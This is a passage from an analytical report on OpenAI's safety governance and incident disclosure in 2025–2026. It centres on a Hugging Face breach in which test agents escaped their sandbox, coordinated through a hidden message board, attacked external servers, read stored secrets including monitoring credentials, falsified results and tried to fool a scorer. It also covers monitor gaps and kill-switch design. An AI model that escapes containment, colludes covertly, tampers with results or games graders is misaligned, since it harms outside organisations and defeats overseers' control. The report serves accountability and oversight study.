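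OpenAI had already addressed this objection when it published the new policy, saying that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond current law. The two sides largely agree on the facts. OpenAI still describes the stricter rules as its policy, but a regulator enforcing SB 53 would measure it against the weaker ones. This makes the SSC more important, because its power to halt a release does not depend on either framework.

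### Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team

The directors also depend on the people who measure the dangers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness to develop threat models, run capability tests and help determine when a model needed more safeguards. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July.

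OpenAI denied this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). The spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report. Constantin's article acknowledges that its publisher, The Next Web, should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

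Both sides accept that OpenAI made senior staff in existing teams responsible for different dangers, so they partly disagree about whether to call this arrangement a team. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the agreements, places the team's end just before the Hugging Face breach. The *Financial Times* places it a couple of weeks afterward, so the change is unlikely to have caused the breach.

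Constantin objected that no single team now had a complete view. OpenAI answers that one executive does, and the SAG can also compare findings across subjects. Specialists who work closely with the people building the models may assess some risks better. But they may feel more pressure from those colleagues, and they could miss a danger that combines two subjects. For example, an autonomous model that attacks the company's own systems concerns both cybersecurity and AI research.

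### Two boards with mostly the same directors

Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the PBC they are supposed to control. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only director who served on the Foundation's board alone. Two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July, and Not For Private Gain noted that each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

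A director who sits on both boards can approve an ambitious sales plan in one meeting and then have to judge in another whether a model in that plan is safe. The agreements require yearly training for these directors on their duties to each board, given by the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. CalMatters reported that OpenAI had not responded when asked for details of safeguards for the Foundation's independence.

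One argument for the overlap is that directors of the business hear about its plans and problems directly. A fully separate Foundation board might know less and would have to rely on reports from the company it controls. Kolter's position is a reasonable compromise, since he can attend the PBC's meetings without being responsible for its commercial success.

*OpenAI Report Card* also alleges personal conflicts of interest. It cites evidence from the Musk trial that D'Angelo, a founding member of the SSC, holds shares in Cerebras, as Altman does, and that Cerebras signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. The shares give D'Angelo a personal interest in OpenAI's growth, which directors must ignore under the mission-only rule. Owning them does not show that he misjudged any safety question.

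### Paul Christiano's appointment and recusals

The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September 2026, several weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join the board and the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. He attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He joined six days after AFP reported the start of Astra's release, so he had no vote on any earlier approval by the committee.

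Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models. The Foundation said he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI, and from all model evaluations, "as a Senior Technical Advisor". The recusal therefore applies to his government job, and he can still judge OpenAI's models as a member of the committee.

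*OpenAI Report Card* suggests that Christiano's appointment was closer to a public relations move, made during an uproar over the company's safety practices. The timing fits, but Christiano is an odd choice for a company that only wants to reassure people. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

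His expertise should help with questions that an ordinary director would struggle to ask, such as whether a model recognised a test and held back. But he has only one vote on the committee, and two of the Foundation's 11 directors now serve only on the Foundation's board. He also asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but they can't yet judge the committee's own decisions that way.

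### Part-time directors and the question of staff

The committee's members are all part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that anyone worked full-time to support their oversight. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March, mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and had no chief executive. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Calvin also signed the coalition's 2026 report, so his comment and the report are not independent.

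At the Musk trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The coalition thought this ignored the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company. But Taylor was answering a question about research, and it makes sense for the people who build the models to do most of the safety work.

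The SSC could borrow the PBC's staff under the agreements, but they would probably still depend on PBC managers for pay and promotion. If the committee had a few analysts of its own, it could follow up a doubtful result without first asking the executives who had presented it. The Foundation could probably afford to hire them. The coalition valued the Foundation's stake in the company at close to $200 billion, and the Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in a year.

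### The first annual mission report

The PBC promised California that it would publish a report showing its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Counting from the restructuring, the first was due by late October 2026. None had appeared by 3 September, and there is no clear sign that OpenAI has published one since, so it has apparently not yet disclosed anything about the committee through these reports. OpenAI may be counting the year differently and plan to publish later.

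The Not For Private Gain coalition has asked OpenAI to explain in the report when the SSC used its powers, how the committee learned of safety incidents, and what staff and money it has. The memorandum doesn't require any of this, and OpenAI could meet its obligation with a report on its products and research that never mentions the SSC. But OpenAI could answer most of the coalition's questions without giving competitors anything useful, and Kolter has already disclosed in open court how many formal delays there have been.

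## The Hugging Face breach, May–July 2026: warnings that did not reach OpenAI's leaders

The SSC can act on a danger only if someone at OpenAI recognises it and reports it upwards. On three occasions between late May and early July 2026, OpenAI staff saw that AI agents had got past the limits of the closed environments in which the company trained and tested them. The work continued, with a short interruption in July. From 11 to 13 July, agents in a new round of tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

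An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In July, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment without open internet access, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. A few used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

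OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but they found ways to leave notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software, and to reach the internet through it. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says its own customers' data were unaffected.

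### What staff saw and what they decided

OpenAI first described the agents' message board in detail at a security conference on 5 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported, based on that presentation, that the message board had been "unknown to OpenAI employees". The technical report, published three weeks later, shows that this was wrong, because staff had noticed the message board at least twice before the breach. The table below follows the technical report. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) adds that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models had attacked it.

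| Date (2026) | What happened | Who noticed | Decision | Who did not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used the message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team that OpenAI has not identified | Not public | The leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run used the message board and moved through the internal network | On-call responders, after an automatic security alert | They advised that the run need not stop | Apparently the same leaders |
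| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashed the software service, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Incident responders | Take the service offline, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild it | The leaders of the response were unaware of the message board |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running | OpenAI has not said who approved the restart | Resume the hacking evaluations | Possibly whoever approved it |
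| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an unusually automated attack | Hugging Face, then OpenAI as one of its customers | OpenAI asked whether its own data were safe | Neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI's responders, with Hugging Face's help | Stop the evaluation, inform Hugging Face and announce the finding on 21 July | No public date for when the SSC learned of it |

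The alert of 27 June is the most puzzling entry. The responders on duty that day correctly worked out that agents were using a message board. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, more than a week later, its existence was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The technical report doesn't explain why the responders' finding had apparently not reached those leaders. Perhaps the responders closed the case as harmless, so nobody looked at it again when the service crashed.

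OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a more accessible account published the same day, mentions the observation in late May, but its timeline jumps from 26 June to 4 July and leaves out the alert. It is franker about responsibility, however. It says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says only that they "could have".

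Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concluded that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. That is a fair reading, but the public record does not show who at OpenAI learned of each warning. The internal team may have kept its May observation to itself or reported it to someone who did nothing. OpenAI has also not said what Sam Altman or other senior executives knew before 20 July. The "leaders" in its account are those responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

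### Why each decision could look reasonable

In late May the behaviour probably looked like a fault in training. Models often find unintended ways to earn a reward, which researchers call reward hacking, and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has seen. In the first note on the message board, an agent only asked other agents for a missing file. The agents wrote such notes using credentials OpenAI had given them to install software, and at least one experiment that month had permission to use the internet. Someone who saw a few notes and some unexpected traffic could easily have treated them as another fault to fix.

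By 27 June the evidence was stronger, but it came from a hacking test, where people expect hacking. Stopping a large run also wastes expensive computing time. But the responders had seen the agents moving through OpenAI's own network, which was not one of the targets OpenAI had asked them to attack. The responders also seem not to have known how far the agents had got. Agents had gained administrator control of the software service on 26 June, but OpenAI describes finding this only on 5 July.

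The on-call staff "advised", but OpenAI has not said whom they advised or who made the final decision. If the researchers running the test decided, they were relying on security staff to judge the danger, while the security staff may have assumed that the researchers understood what their agents were doing.

On 5 July, engineers took the service offline, preserved its storage, removed the exposed credentials, blocked the known weakness and reported it to the software's maker. This was a competent response by ordinary security standards, and after a human break-in it would usually be enough to restart. But OpenAI was about to run the same research model again. The model had trained while agents were using the earlier message board, and OpenAI later found that the model's training had in some cases rewarded agents for probing the systems around them. Agents were back on the public internet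 just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than a day after evaluations resumed, and had built another message board by that evening.

Security engineers had asked how the agents got in and had found the correct answer. Alignment researchers, who study whether models do what people intend, would have been more likely to ask why agents with separate tasks were cooperating and whether they would try again. OpenAI now accepts that such behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories" and that several specialist teams may have to assess it together.

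OpenAI's reorganisation of its preparedness work that summer could help with this. Greg Brockman said it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech. But closer contact between teams will not be enough if each team can assume that handling a warning is another team's job.

All of these decisions relied on confidence in the sandbox. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. This is a good defence of the original design but a weaker one of the restart on 7 July, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had defeated the controls around one of the sandbox's main services. The company could not learn how many other flaws remained by repairing the ones it had found.

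OpenAI's contact with Hugging Face on 17 July also had an ordinary explanation. OpenAI was a customer and wanted to know whether the attacker had taken its data. But someone who knew about the message board, the unauthorised internet access and the unusually automated attack might have suspected that they were connected. OpenAI made the connection three days later, when its investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker had taken the same credentials. By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems. Axios reported that they were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool.

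### Why the monitors were not running

Agents built on current models write out much of their reasoning as they work. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second AI system checks this reasoning and the agent's actions for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI already monitored many of its most advanced training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents this way, but not the evaluations that led to the breach.

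OpenAI has given only a partial explanation. According to Fortune, the company said it had monitored the "highest risk workloads". It is hard to see why a hacking test with the safeguards turned off was not among them, unless the people who set the priorities trusted the sandbox to contain it. The extra computing that monitoring requires may also have played a part. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models.

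To measure how well the models could hack, OpenAI had to switch off the filters that block hacking. But a monitor that only read logs and raised an alarm would not have reduced the models' abilities, so the need for an accurate test does not explain the gap in monitoring. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that watching agents' logs closely is "101 of agent monitoring".

OpenAI says that the monitors it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. According to Business Today, OpenAI later said that when it replayed the recorded activity, its expanded monitoring system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

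OpenAI produced these results by replaying the incident when it already knew what had happened. It acknowledges that, for its review of old records, it used lessons from the investigation to improve how its monitors spotted this kind of behaviour. Replaying a known incident also doesn't show how many false alarms the same monitor would raise in an ordinary week. The two later figures together suggest that OpenAI counted from the night of 9 July, when an agent bypassed the network controls, but its own timeline shows agents reaching the internet almost two days earlier.

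The broad claim is still plausible, because the agents were open about what they were doing. One reasoned that the activity on the message board was "clearly infrastructure hacking" and declined to join in. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary, agrees that reasonable monitoring would have caught the attack, and adds that the growing misbehaviour during training "was not that hidden".

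It is much less certain that an alarm would have prevented the breach. OpenAI's security tools did raise one on 27 June, and the people who investigated it understood much of what was happening but let the run continue. A replay can show when the alert would have gone out, but not how its recipient would have responded.

### What METR and Redwood Research examined

OpenAI invited outside researchers from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

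Wijk and colleagues' account of the motive differs from OpenAI's technical report, which emphasises that agents were looking for solutions to the test online. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours they had found a way to generate correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer. OpenAI was not using such a check.

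The outside researchers also found that around 7% of the agents' records contained results the agents had falsified, although all the cases they found were small experiments. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, a distinction that matters to anyone who relies on a monitor. Wijk and colleagues could not address the difference because they had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

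The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' raw reasoning. They accepted no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say otherwise. They acknowledge that, because the records were so long, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to analyse them, and that it made errors they did not catch for some time.

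Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and Greenblatt, in a short summary of the inquiry, both give the review period as 7–13 July. The full report gives the formal period as 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the data the researchers reviewed came from 7 July or later. The researchers could not have examined the late May observation under either set of dates.

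Wider dates alone would not have brought the earlier warnings into the inquiry. The alert of 27 June and the outage of 4 July were already within the formal period, but the seven questions that the researchers agreed with OpenAI did not cover what its staff had noticed or whom they had told. The questions concerned the models, their instructions, and what the agents did and why. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. Wijk and colleagues mention the outage and the restart, but rely largely on what OpenAI told them.

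One argument for a narrow inquiry is speed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself has said a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a smaller one can establish basic facts sooner. But a reader commenting on an online copy of *Brief independent investigation* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted outsiders to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

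OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike, which helped validate OpenAI's key findings. Even so, the public account of who knew what in May and June comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company included facts that embarrass it, which is some reason to trust the account, but no independent investigator has published a review of it.

### The 30-minute rule and Control Room

After 20 July OpenAI was much slower to restart work than it had been two weeks earlier. OpenAI said in an 18 August post that it had paused work with its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

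OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page people at any hour. If those people cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, uncertainty seems to have been a reason to carry on.

The 30-minute rule alone might not have changed the decision on 27 June. The responders had little doubt about what was happening but thought it was acceptable in a hacking test, and a responder who believed the same today could record the alert as a false positive. Another part of OpenAI's plan addresses this more directly. The company is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, each with a severity level. Its examples include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, both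 of which were visible on 27 June. The plan also covers warnings from employees, such as the one in late May, and is supposed to settle who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

OpenAI said in August that it was still developing this list. The people on call are also still responsible for the pause, although OpenAI is working on ways to end an evaluation if nobody responds to an alert.

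In November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping models. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job receives an identification number, and that the software running the model must check that the job still has permission before producing more output. If a person or a monitor withdraws permission, the model stops within 35 seconds. Any job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system is designed to halt model output if the system itself fails.

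A central register of jobs should also make reports to management more accurate. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family was shut down. On 29 July, OpenAI found another, little-used version of the model still running and shut it down. Anyone who told an executive or director on 24 July that all this work had stopped would have been wrong through no fault of their own.

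Control Room would not have helped on 27 June, because nobody had decided to stop the run. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* makes the general point that the 35 seconds begin only once someone or something gives the instruction to stop. It adds that OpenAI has published neither independent test results nor figures on how often it has used the system.

### The network incident of September 2026

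The new arrangements were tested in September, before OpenAI announced Control Room, when a model in training took advantage of a network misconfiguration and reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way, according to Business Today. The model had contacted an outside chatbot, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

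This is better evidence than the replays, because the monitor had to detect something that OpenAI had not already studied. A human review came 18 minutes after the breach. In July, OpenAI did not understand what the agents had done on the internet until about 12 days after they returned to it.

OpenAI's other precautions also failed again in this incident. After July it had restricted network access across its research systems with several layers of controls, but a configuration error still left a way out. The sandbox did not contribute to the speed of the response. These figures also come from OpenAI and describe an incident its monitor caught, so they would not include any incidents it missed.

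The published times end when the review began, so they do not show whether staff met the 30-minute rule. The September warning, which began with an automatic monitor, did lead to a company-wide decision, unlike any of the warnings before the July breach. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the first, a two-week halt to reinforcement learning for models intended for release, followed the Hugging Face breach.

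### When the Safety and Security Committee learned of the breach

The earliest public sign that the SSC knew of the incident came on 24 July, when an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing it "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The committee therefore knew by the fourth day after OpenAI recognised its own role. It may have known on the first, but OpenAI has not said when it was told.

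The technical report says that the response teams regularly updated executive leadership and that the investigation and repairs have been subject to review through OpenAI's safety governance processes. It describes the roles of the Safety Advisory Group and the SSC but does not say what either body asked for or changed.

There is no public evidence that anyone told the SSC about the earlier warnings. The leaders of incident response did not know about the message board, so they could not have briefed directors on it. On 5 July, however, they knew that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, and they considered this serious enough to take the service offline and inform its maker. It is unknown whether they also considered it a matter for the SSC.

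OpenAI's published description of its new escalation rules covers which teams must respond and who may stop or restart a run, but it does not mention a level of severity at which someone must inform the SSC. Under a 24-hour reporting rule like Boeing's, someone at OpenAI would have had to decide on 5 July whether its agents' takeover of an internal service was significant, and the directors might have been able to ask about it before the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

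## Late disclosure to authorities and affected organisations, 2025–2026

People outside a laboratory are often even less able than its directors to learn of an incident, because they may have no way of knowing about it until the company tells them.

Three dates matter in each case: when the event occurred, when the company learned of it, and when it told the people affected or the authorities. How quickly a company discovers an event depends mostly on its monitoring, while how quickly it then tells anyone depends on decisions by its staff and executives, for which a board can set rules. In the Hugging Face breach, nearly all the delay came before discovery, since OpenAI informed Hugging Face and the public within about a day of recognising that the agents were its own.

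### Tumbler Ridge: a decision not to call the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools and human investigators flagged a ChatGPT account for possible misuse for violence, according to Geo News' *Sam Altman apologizes over failure to alert police before Canada mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI banned the account. It decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for reporting to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to ABP Live's *Sam Altman Apologises After OpenAI Fails To Flag Police*. The company's review had found no imminent danger.

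On 10 February 2026, the account's owner, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and her 11-year-old stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and an educator at a school before taking her own life. At least 25 other people were injured. OpenAI disclosed afterwards that it had known about the account. CNA's *OpenAI chief apologizes for not reporting shooting suspect to police* summarised a letter dated 23 April in which Sam Altman said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police.

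OpenAI found the account eight months before the attack but chose not to report it. Altman apologised for that choice but did not make clear whether the reporting threshold was too high or staff had misapplied a sensible one.

There is a serious argument for a high threshold for reporting users to the police. If one in a million of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users at the time wrote something each week that met a looser standard, police forces would receive 500 reports a week, nearly all of them about people who would never hurt anyone. Users, including those looking for help, would also have reason to stop confiding in ChatGPT about violent thoughts. But in this case, investigators at OpenAI had already reviewed the account and thought it serious enough to ban. A rule requiring a senior person to consider a police report for every account banned on such grounds would cover far fewer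 people.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in a US federal court in California in September, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Sam Altman sued over Tumbler Ridge school shooting* (2026). The province alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a blog post that relies on the *Guardian*. The province bases this claim on whistleblowers who had spoken to the *Wall Street Journal*. The allegation is therefore reported here only indirectly, and it needs much better support before anyone treats it as established.

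If the allegation is true, the staff's warning reached the chief executive, and better escalation would not have helped. The allegation is also compatible with OpenAI's account, because leaders may have overruled the staff after deciding that the case fell below the threshold for calling the police. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not have brought the matter to the SSC, because it concerns harm on a much larger scale. The committee's members could still ask who sets the threshold and how many cases have fallen just short of it.

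### The Medicare portal: 84 days from access to notice

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the model was searching for answers during an evaluation and saw no personal health records. The company learned of the access in August, while reviewing old incidents because of the Hugging Face breach. It notified the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breaches public later that month.

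The government therefore learned of the access 84 days after it happened. OpenAI is responsible for both parts of that delay. Discovery took 44 to 74 days, depending on when in August it occurred, and notification took another 10 to 40. Slow detection was the larger problem. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, about three weeks before the Medicare access, and a stricter response then might have prevented the later access.

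Hugging Face had noticed its intruders and gone to the police, but the Australian government depended on OpenAI to report the Medicare portal breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

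Altman had declined to appear at the hearing, so Kwon apologised for the company and answered the questions. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Asked why nobody had gone straight to ministers, he said that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He did not defend either decision, and the word "people" does not indicate how senior they were.

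A company can reasonably wait a short time for the facts, because a hasty warning can be wrong and send the recipient looking in the wrong place. But an agency needs very little information to start preserving its logs and checking the affected website, and some of those logs may disappear while the company investigates. Kwon accepted this in substance, saying OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately, even with partial information. KBC reported his claim that, the week before the hearing, the company had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. He credited new real-time monitoring, so both detection and reporting had apparently become faster.

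Information Age reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The company was reviewing tests back to November 2025, a search that covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. Because monitoring was missing at the time, victims of any intrusion it finds from the first months of that period will learn of it nearly a year late, even if OpenAI notifies them promptly.

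### Breaches during tests at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, broke into real systems. Anthropic announced on 30 July 2026 that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

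Anthropic made its July announcement a day before the main press coverage, which suggests that it acted on its own initiative, but also nine days after OpenAI had announced its role in the Hugging Face breach, when every laboratory had an obvious reason to search its records. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that after that breach the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no intrusions into Australian government websites. The earliest of the breaches announced in July had gone undisclosed for up to four months. Without a clear date for when Anthropic discovered the breaches, it is impossible to tell how much of that time passed before discovery and how much after.

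Even less is public about Meta. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that Meta, like Anthropic, said it had found that its AI systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have. That wording suggests Meta found the problem itself, but doesn't show whether Meta announced it before or after journalists asked. NPR did not name Google among the companies with such breaches.

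| Case | Event | Company knew | Disclosure | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | Account activity found in June 2025 | June 2025 | After the attack of 10 February 2026 | A decision not to report |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | Slow detection, then slow reporting |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | By 21 July 2026 | Slow detection |
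| Anthropic's first three breaches | From April 2026 | Unclear | 30 July 2026 | Unclear |

The number of incidents laboratories disclose is a poor basis for comparing them. A company that searches 50 petabytes of records will find more incidents than a company that searches none, and a company with few disclosures may have contained its models well or may not have looked. Directors should be at least as interested in how the company searched as in what it found.

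### Reporting deadlines in California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

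The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and the law defines such a risk by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth category is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

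The Medicare portal access probably met none of these conditions, because nobody was hurt and the data were not sensitive, so the law probably would not have required OpenAI to report it to California. The Hugging Face breach is less clear. The agents involved were trying to fool an automated scorer, which might count as deceiving the developer, but OpenAI could argue that a hacking test gone wrong did not show the required increase in risk. The law does not entitle the victim of a breach to notice, though data breach laws may.

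The European Union's code of practice sets a lower threshold for reporting and shorter deadlines. Companies that sign it promise to send a first report to the EU's AI Office within two days if their model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Hugging Face breach would probably have fallen under the five-day limit. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

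Most of the known breaches happened in training or testing, so it matters whether these rules cover unreleased models. SB 53 does so fairly clearly. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, regardless of public release, and it also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The European position is less certain. The code calls for risk management throughout a model's life, including development, but it rests on an EU law that applies to models placed on the European market and largely exempts earlier research and testing. A company could argue that the code doesn't cover a research model it never meant to sell. OpenAI would have had difficulty arguing this about the Hugging Face attack, because one of the models that took part, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale.

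Neither set of rules would have required OpenAI to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge account. Both cover past incidents involving a model, whereas OpenAI had a user who might do serious harm in the future.

In both systems, the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of the incident. A five-day limit could have brought the Medicare notice forward by up to five weeks, but it would not have shortened the six weeks or more that OpenAI took to notice the incident. A strict deadline could even give a company a weak incentive not to look very hard for incidents. It may also be unclear when a company "discovers" something. After the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew things that the leaders of incident response apparently did not. If a junior employee's knowledge counts as the company's, poor escalation can put the company in breach of the law before any executive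 has heard of the problem. Directors therefore have a legal as well as a practical reason to insist that staff escalate warnings quickly.

### California's complaint against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August 2026. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its factual allegations "based on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes them but does not claim to know them first-hand.

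Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that its testing is a public nuisance. Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53. He says OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight when it did not. NPR's report that OpenAI acknowledged after the breach that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important gives this some support. The state would still have to show that particular public statements were misleading when OpenAI made them.

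The allegation about missed warnings is less precise. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. That wording leaves open whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them, the distinction that matters most for judging management. He also writes that OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In its published account, OpenAI instead credits its own investigators with making the connection, with Hugging Face's help.

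### The figure of 80

The state alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR, the state says this is more incidents than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

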